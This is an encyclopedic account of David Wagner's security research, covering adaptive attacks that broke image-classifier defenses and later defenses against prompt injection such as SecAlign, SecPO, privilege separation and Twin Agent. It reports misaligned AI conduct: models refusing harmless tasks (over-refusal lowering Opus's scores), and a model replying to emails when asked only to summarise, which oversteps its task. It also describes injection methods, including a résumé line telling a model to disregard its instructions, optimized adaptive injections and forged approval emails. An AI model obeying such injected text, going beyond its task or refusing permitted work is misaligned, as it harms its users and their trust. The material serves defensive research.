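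The best of the ten detectors ran the classifier many times with different neurons switched off at random and flagged an image if the answers varied. Their first adaptive attack on it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the examples. They then changed the attack to fool many randomized copies of the network at once, and it succeeded 98% of the time. The change to CIFAR-10 images had to be five times larger than before, though it was still invisible. They called this detector the only defense "not completely broken". They had to rebuild seven of the ten methods because the designers had not released code, so the original versions may have performed somewhat better.

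### Obfuscated gradients

Wagner gave a keynote at the security conference ACM CCS on October 31, 2017. His abstract, *Security and Machine Learning* (Wagner, 2017), called modern methods "fragile and easily attacked". According to Synced's *David Wagner on Adversarial Machine Learning at ACM CCS’17* (2017), he said in the talk that "No known effective defense exists". He said that hiding the network's parameters, adding randomness and making the network non-differentiable (so that it has no gradient to compute) do not work, because an attacker can build adversarial examples on another network and transfer them.

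Three months later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) gave a more systematic account of why such ideas fail in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defenses accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, leaving out defenses with mathematical proofs and those that claimed security only against attackers who could not see inside the network. Seven of the nine relied on what they named obfuscated gradients, meaning that the design of the defense deprives the attacker of a useful gradient. Attackers use the gradient to find nearby adversarial examples, so removing it makes those examples harder to find by the usual method but does not move them further from the original images.

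Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues ran the network forward with the real encoding, but computed the gradient as if the encoding were a smooth ramp. This gradient was slightly wrong at every step but accurate enough to guide the attack. Their attack reduced the network's accuracy to 0%, from the 50% that the defense's designers had measured under their own attack.

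Randomized defenses required a different attack. If the network resizes each image at random, the gradient from a single run is unreliable, so the attack averages gradients over many runs. One team had dismissed an attack over a large number of random choices as "computationally impossible", but the averaging attack reduced its defense's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

| Defense at ICLR 2018 | What spoiled the gradient | Test images | Accuracy left under attack |
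|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Missing or wrong gradient | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Missing or wrong gradient, randomness | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Missing or wrong gradient | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomness | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Very long computation | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
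| Defense-GAN | Very long computation | Digits | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Nothing | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Nothing | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The permitted size of the change differs between rows, so the table does not rank the defenses. Athalye and colleagues considered six of the seven fully broken and Defense-GAN partly broken.

Accounts of Wagner's career often credit the Carlini-Wagner attack with breaking 20 defenses, which slightly overstates what the papers show. The count of 20 comes from defensive distillation, ten detectors, the six ICLR defenses, and three more that Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*. Defense-GAN would make 21. But the total includes the randomized detector, which Carlini and Wagner considered not completely broken, and several of the ICLR defenses were broken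 with other gradient methods.

### Adversarial training and the objections

The two defenses that kept their claims were both forms of adversarial training, in which the defender generates attacks during training and teaches the model to resist them. In the version by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, training looks for network weights θ that minimize the average of

max over allowed δ of loss(x + δ),

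where the loss measures how wrong the network is. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimization corrects the network's response. On CIFAR-10, with each pixel free to move by up to 8 of 256 brightness levels, the trained network still classified 47% of images correctly. An undefended network scores about zero. It is a real gain, but more than half the images still fell, and Athalye and colleagues noted that the protection carried over poorly to other kinds of change and was hard to achieve on large image collections.

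How well adversarial training works also depends on the attack used in training. The thermometer encoding paper reported 80% accuracy for a model that combined the encoding with adversarial training, but the training used a weak attack. Under a stronger attack, accuracy fell to 30%, lower than with adversarial training alone.

Athalye and colleagues tested each method under the threat model stated in its own paper. They argued that any believable attacker should at least know the network's architecture and training method and be able to query it. Some designers objected that the tests assumed too powerful an attacker. The designers of the input transformations told Athalye and colleagues that their defense might hold up better if the attacker did not know exactly how it reassembled images. The researchers behind local intrinsic dimensionality said they had never intended it as a defense.

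The dispute over MagNet was about how much the attacker should be assumed to know. MagNet uses additional networks to reject suspicious images and clean up the rest. Meng and Chen's *MagNet* (2017) reported over 99% accuracy against the Carlini-Wagner attack when the attacker was unaware of the defense. Carlini and Wagner trained 32 substitute networks, built examples to fool all of them, and got at least 99% past the real MagNet. Other researchers, in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L₁-based Adversarial Examples* (2018), objected that this was "a much stronger threat model". But Meng and Chen had claimed security against an attacker who knew everything about the defense except its parameters, the case Carlini and Wagner tested. The same critics also broke MagNet with an attacker who knew nothing about it.

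A more basic objection is that real attackers have no reason to keep their changes invisible. Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* points out that someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could hang a fake branch in front of it. David Evans, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, has argued that the prevailing definitions of adversarial examples are probably not the right ones. Wagner and his coauthors largely agreed. In their conference talk, Athalye and colleagues called the small-change definition "Not complete" but easy to formalize. Carlini later defended it by arguing that it is harder to fool a network with small changes, so an attacker who can do that can also succeed with larger ones. His argument justifies using small changes to show that a defense is broken, but it does not help a defender, because a network that withstands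 small changes may still miss a stop sign behind a branch.

### After 2018

Adaptive testing quickly became common. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated that almost no new defenses were tested this way in 2017, a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. They then circumvented thirteen recent defenses, almost all of which had been through such tests. The designers had often reused attacks that had broken earlier defenses and had not adapted them to their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

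*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) credits their guidelines with greatly reducing the number of poor defenses that attract attention, and lists adversarial training among the few methods that still offer any advantage. In *The Adversarial Mind*, a Cognitive Revolution interview looking back on 2024, Carlini said adversarially trained classifiers are 50% to 70% accurate under attack. At 70%, he said, an attacker has to try four times. If the attempts are independent, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%.

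He also described taking an hour or two to break a defense that a top security conference had recently published. The network's softmax gave gradients of exactly zero, the same fault that had made defensive distillation look strong in 2016.

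## Defending language models against prompt injection

An attacker can mislead a language model with words, much as an adversarial example misleads an image classifier with pixels. In his 2024 keynote, *Security for Large Language Models*, Wagner gave the example of an employer who asks a model to rate job applicants from 1 to 10 based on their résumés. The model gives one résumé a 6. The applicant then adds a sentence to the list of programming languages, telling the model to disregard its instructions and answer 10, and the model answers 10.

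In prompt injection, instructions hidden in outside data, such as a web page, an email or a résumé, take over a model's task. The attack works because the model receives the user's request and the outside data as one stretch of text, and does not reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the text it should only read. A jailbreak, by contrast, comes from the user, who words a request so that the model breaks its own safety rules. In Wagner's example, a model refuses to tell a racist joke but writes one when the user asks for it as part of a short story. In prompt injection the user is the victim, and the injected instruction may be as harmless in itself as "answer 10", so a filter for dangerous requests would not catch it.

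The damage can be much worse when the model is an agent, meaning it can take actions such as sending email or running code. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) list attacks on real products, including one that made Google's Bard leak private conversations and one that made Anthropic's computer-use agent download and run malware.

### Training the model to ignore injections

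Wagner's group first tried to fix the model itself. *StruQ* (2024), by his students Sizhe Chen and Chawin Sitawarin with Julien Piet and Wagner, introduced "structured queries". A front-end program puts the trusted instruction and the untrusted data in separately marked parts of the input. The researchers then train the model to answer the trusted instruction correctly on examples that have an extra instruction planted in the data. In his keynote, Wagner reported that this cut the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved, from 96% to 1%. This rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets.

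StruQ did much worse when a computer optimized the wording of the injection. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) report in *SecAlign* that such attacks succeeded more than half the time. They attribute this to a difference between classifiers and language models. A classifier has few possible labels, so making the right one more likely makes the wrong ones less likely. But a language model has countless possible answers, so training can make the right one more likely while leaving the attacker's answer quite likely too.

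SecAlign therefore trains the model on both a good and a bad answer to the same prompt. Suppose the instruction asks for a recipe, and the data contains the word "omelette" followed by a planted question about the origins of yoga. The good answer is an omelette recipe and the bad one is about yoga. Training raises the probability of the good answer relative to the bad one, a technique that developers already used to teach models human preferences. SecAlign needs no human judges, because the program that plants the question can also label which answer is bad. It reduced the success rates of most optimized attacks to below 10%, although the researchers had trained the model only on simple ones.

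The following year, *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reported that SecAlign's security had greatly reduced a model's ability to complete tasks. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks such as handling email and bank payments, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model completed 59.8% of the tasks, and its SecAlign version completed 6.2%. SecAlign's training had always put the injection at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore the last instruction, which in an agent's input was often the user's own request.

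Meta-SecAlign plants about half the injections at the beginning instead, and uses the model's own earlier answers as training examples. The retrained Llama completed 84.5% of the AgentDojo tasks, and the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time. (The improvement over the original model was peculiar to this Llama, and its cause is unclear.)

These low rates no longer hold. They came mostly from fixed attacks, which had also made many image defenses look strong. When Chen and colleagues ran an adaptive attack that used the 70B model's gradients, it succeeded 47.1% of the time on an instruction-following test. Later attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time without access to the model's internals.

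### SecPO

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, published in October 2026, traced this failure to two faults in the training. One was in the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Call a model's "lead" on some input the log-probability of the good answer minus that of the bad one. Meta-SecAlign used

loss = −log σ(β × [model's lead on the attacked input − reference's lead on the attacked input]),

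where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), β is a constant (0.1 in this work), and the reference is a frozen copy of the model from before the training. Comparing the model with the reference keeps it from drifting so far that it loses its other abilities. On attacked inputs, though, the reference obeys the attacker, so the loss was holding the model close to the behavior it was supposed to unlearn. SecPO changes one term:

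loss = −log σ(β × [model's lead on the attacked input − reference's lead on the clean input]).

The defended model's answer to an attacked input should be compared with the original model's answer to the clean input, which is the same text without the injection, because an ideal defended model would give the same answer.

An example with made-up numbers shows the size of the difference. The reference's lead is +50 on the clean input and −50 on the attacked one. Partway through training, the model's lead on the attacked input reaches 0, so it is still as likely to give the bad answer as the good one. Under the old loss, the model is already 50 ahead of the reference, so the pressure to improve further is proportional to σ(−5), which is under 1% of the maximum. Under the new loss, the model is 50 behind, so the pressure is proportional to σ(5), which is over 99% of the maximum.

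The other fault was that Meta-SecAlign trained on weak attacks. To address this, Chen and colleagues adapted adversarial training from image classifiers. For each training example, a second language model proposes eight injections, a third scores how well they work on the model in training, and the best one guides the next round. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the model in training learns from the strongest injection found. Training a small Llama model this way took 18 hours on 16 high-end GPUs. The researchers then reused the injections to train Qwen3.6-27B, a larger open model, without generating new ones.

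| Test of Qwen3.6-27B | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: fixed attacks that succeeded | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0% |
| AgentDojo: adaptive attacks that succeeded | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| AgentDojo: tasks completed, no attack | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |
| AgentDyn: tasks completed, no attack | 71.7% | 76.7% | 71.7% |

The adaptive test had 80 cases, and the attacker could make up to 800 attempts at each. The attacker succeeded in 65 cases against the undefended model, 63 against Meta-SecAlign and 7 against SecPO. Meta-SecAlign, which looked nearly perfect under fixed attacks, gave almost no protection against a persistent attacker. SecPO's improvement is far too large to be chance, although with only 80 cases, the attacker's true success rate against it could plausibly be from 4% to 17%. The result is more convincing because the test used a type of attack that the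 training had not included.

On a separate instruction-following test, the same kind of adaptive attack succeeded 93.7% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. Training on stronger attacks lowered that rate to 60.9%, and adding the new loss lowered it to 13.3%.

Training hardly changed the model's usefulness. Its average score across six tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following was 88.9% before training and 89.1% after. AgentDyn is a harder test because its tasks require the agent to change its plan based on what it reads. In one task, the user wants a replacement for a pair of running shoes if their rating is below 4.0. The defended model found a rating of 3.2 in the untrusted data and bought a better pair, so it had not simply learned to ignore such data.

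Chen and colleagues state several limits. The agent must know in advance which text is trusted. They trained and tested the model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Stronger attacks may still defeat the model, and a successful attack on the defended Qwen cost an average of about $35 in model queries, which would not deter a serious criminal. In the attacks that still worked, the injected text often described the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task.

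### Privilege separation

Retraining requires access to the model's weights, which customers of a commercial model do not have. As an alternative, Wang and colleagues, including Chen and Wagner, trained a small model to filter injections out of the data before it reaches the main model. The filter reduced average attack success from over 40% to about 2%, but they did not test it against optimized attacks.

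Privilege separation limits what a model can do if an injection fools it, as Janus did for the helper programs that opened files from the web. The part of the system that handles untrusted input cannot take sensitive actions. In the strict form, a "quarantined" model reads the data, and a "privileged" model acts but never receives the quarantined model's output. This rules out any task in which the agent must decide what to do based on what it has read.

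*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which a quarantined model may pass on numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list, but not free text, which could carry a command.

Their shopping agent has to judge products partly by customer reviews, any of which could contain an injection. The quarantined model reads each review and returns two integers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The acting model receives only the median of each score and the number of reviews, not their text. Suppose five reviews would score 7, 8, 9, 9 and 9 for support, a median of 9. An attacker who hides an injection in one of the reviews scored 9 and takes complete control of the quarantined model's answer can change that score to 0, which lowers the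 median to 8.

The other two agents worked on the same principle. A calendar agent received proposed meeting times as choices from a fixed list. A bug-fixing agent received file numbers, line numbers and a bug category instead of the bug report.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded, before → after | Tasks completed without attack, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 31.7% → 0% | 21.8% → 22.4% |
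| Calendar | 63.0% → 0% | 90.0% → 91.0% |
| Bug fixing | 98.9% → 0% | 68.3% → 45.0% |

These attack success rates of zero are more trustworthy than the early zeros for trained models, because they follow from the design and do not depend on which attacks the researchers tried. But they apply only to the channel the designer restricted. The shopping agent still reads the rest of the product page directly, so a dishonest seller could put an injection in the description.

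The main drawback is reduced flexibility. A bug report explains in ordinary language what went wrong, and a list of line numbers loses much of that explanation, so the bug-fixing agent solved about a third fewer problems. Someone must also design a suitable set of values for every new task, which took considerable trial and error for bug fixing. The method also does not stop plain deception, since a person who posts three fake reviews out of five controls the median without any injection.

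*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, July 2026) recovers some flexibility by giving up the guarantee. An "Explore Agent" reads everything and sends a short hint in ordinary text, usually of at most 100 characters, to a "Safe Agent", which acts. The Explore Agent can see what the Safe Agent has done so far, so it only has to supply what is missing for the next step. The design relies on the observation that attacks on the latest models tend to need long injections. A detector also checks each hint.

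On 232 bug-fixing problems with injections in the bug reports, Twin Agent solved 62.5% and no attack succeeded. The undefended agent solved 61.2% but obeyed 97% of the attacks, while strict separation solved none of the problems. On AgentDojo, with a different model and hints of up to 200 characters, Twin Agent completed 62.9% of the tasks, compared with 30.9% for CaMeL, a stricter design that Carlini coauthored. Twin Agent's performance varied across tasks, falling from 90.5% to 66.7% on workplace chat.

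Hu and colleagues then built an adaptive attack on the bug-fixing version. They optimized short malicious hints against the Safe Agent and got the Explore Agent to pass them on every time. The detector missed at least one hint in 57 of the 232 cases, and in 11 of those the Safe Agent carried out the attack, a success rate of 4.7% across all cases. When the researchers reran those 11 cases five times each, none succeeded, so the successes seem to be random. An attacker can still try again, and if each attempt has an independent 4.7% chance, 20 attempts give about a 62% chance of at least one success. The attack could also have been stronger, but optimizing it over the agent's whole run would have cost too much. Twin Agent roughly doubles the running cost, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it offers no formal guarantee.

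### Whether agents will always be vulnerable

Both approaches assume that an agent can be safe if it never obeys instructions in untrusted data. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) reject this assumption. In their example, an email asks for a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. Whether the agent should pay depends on whether that claim is true.

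Their formal argument compares a situation where the approval is real with one where an attacker has invented it. The two look identical to the agent, so it must pay with the same probability p in both. It therefore falls for the attack with probability p and wrongly blocks the honest request with probability 1 − p. For example, an agent that falls for only 10% of attacks also blocks 90% of honest requests.

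The mathematics is sound but does not establish the "always" in the title, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge. It applies only when the agent cannot tell the two situations apart. An agent that can look up the approval in company records or ask the user avoids the dilemma, but is somewhat slower and less independent. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that claims an agent cannot check will become more common as agents do more on their own.

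Their experiments show that the problem already exists. An attacking model wrote emails to an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had not authorized it to send anything. With repeated attempts, often using messages forged to look like the user's, the attacker got the assistant to send an email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. A model that obeyed only text marked as trusted would ignore such forgeries, but it would also ignore a genuine approval that the user had forwarded.

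They also tested Meta-SecAlign's 70B model on ordinary business emails, some of which claimed that the assistant had permission to reply. When the user had asked only for a summary, the model still replied to 88.2% of the emails that claimed permission and 85.1% of those that did not. The original Llama replied to 54.0% and 49.8%, respectively. The original model already often went beyond its task, and the security training made this worse. The emails contained no attempt to override the model's instructions, so these results are consistent with the low attack rates in *Meta-SecAlign*. They show that resisting injected commands is a narrower skill than judging when to act.

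Wagner and his coauthors concede much of this. Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading information from their definition of prompt injection. Their method would not stop the refund fraud, because the quarantined model could pass on a false approval as "true". Chen and colleagues expect future attacks on models like SecPO to rely on social engineering and false information, such as an invented bug report, and note that people fall for the same tricks. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what counts as prompt injection. SecPO and privilege separation are progress on the narrower problem of hidden commands, but an agent that handles money will also need some way to check what people tell it.

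### Wagner's views on AI risk

In his 2024 keynote, Wagner said that, in his opinion, jailbreaking was not then a great threat to safety, though this could change if models became capable enough. He pointed out that tests rarely measured how much more a jailbroken model would help a criminal than other resources would. He thought other attacks were a greater risk, such as retraining a model on harmful examples to remove its safeguards.

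Wagner was pessimistic about defense, writing of safety training that "right now attacks are way better than defenses". The usual training method improves a model's average behavior, but an attacker looks for the worst case. He said defending against jailbreaks might be too hard and suggested research on continuously monitoring models to block attacks and discover new ones.

His list of wider dangers included people misusing AI for phishing emails written for individual victims, fake video calls impersonating someone the victim knows, misinformation, "dystopian surveillance" and "automated coercion". The keynote also covered attacks on AI systems and careless reliance on them, but not the possibility that an AI system might escape human control.

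Organizations concerned with that possibility have nevertheless helped fund his work. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, recommended $330,000 over three years for his research on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety", under its program on risks from advanced AI. In his keynote, Wagner also thanked the Center for AI Safety, along with Google, OpenAI and the US National Science Foundation. Open Philanthropy also helped fund Meta-SecAlign, type-directed privilege separation and SecPO.

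Wagner shares his more recent positions with co-authors. In October 2026, Chen and four colleagues, with Wagner as last author, asked whether prompt injection is solved and answered, "We do not think so." One reason was that some commercial models seemed to gain security by refusing harmless tasks. Anthropic's Opus 5.0 completed 70.0% of the AgentDyn tasks, compared with 83.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and excessive refusals explained much of Opus's lower score.

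Chen and colleagues also wrote that a model alone can be very robust, contrary to a common view among security researchers. Wagner and a different team had described trained models as "not secure enough" in their paper on type-directed privilege separation. The SecPO results justify some change of mind, but Chen and colleagues still called for several layers of defense, including detectors and sandboxes, because each layer can fail.

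Chen and colleagues' most debatable proposal is that the most capable models should refuse to help build attacks. Strong adaptive attacks now depend on language models to write and refine the injections. If attackers had only weaker models while defenders had authorized access to the best ones, defenders could train against stronger attacks than they would meet in practice. Chen and colleagues present this benefit as a hypothesis, and their own work suggests it may be small. They found that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refused to help, while Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek models still helped. To let other researchers test defenses cheaply, they released a version of the adaptive attack that runs on MiniMax and DeepSeek models and costs less than $200 for all 80 AgentDojo cases.
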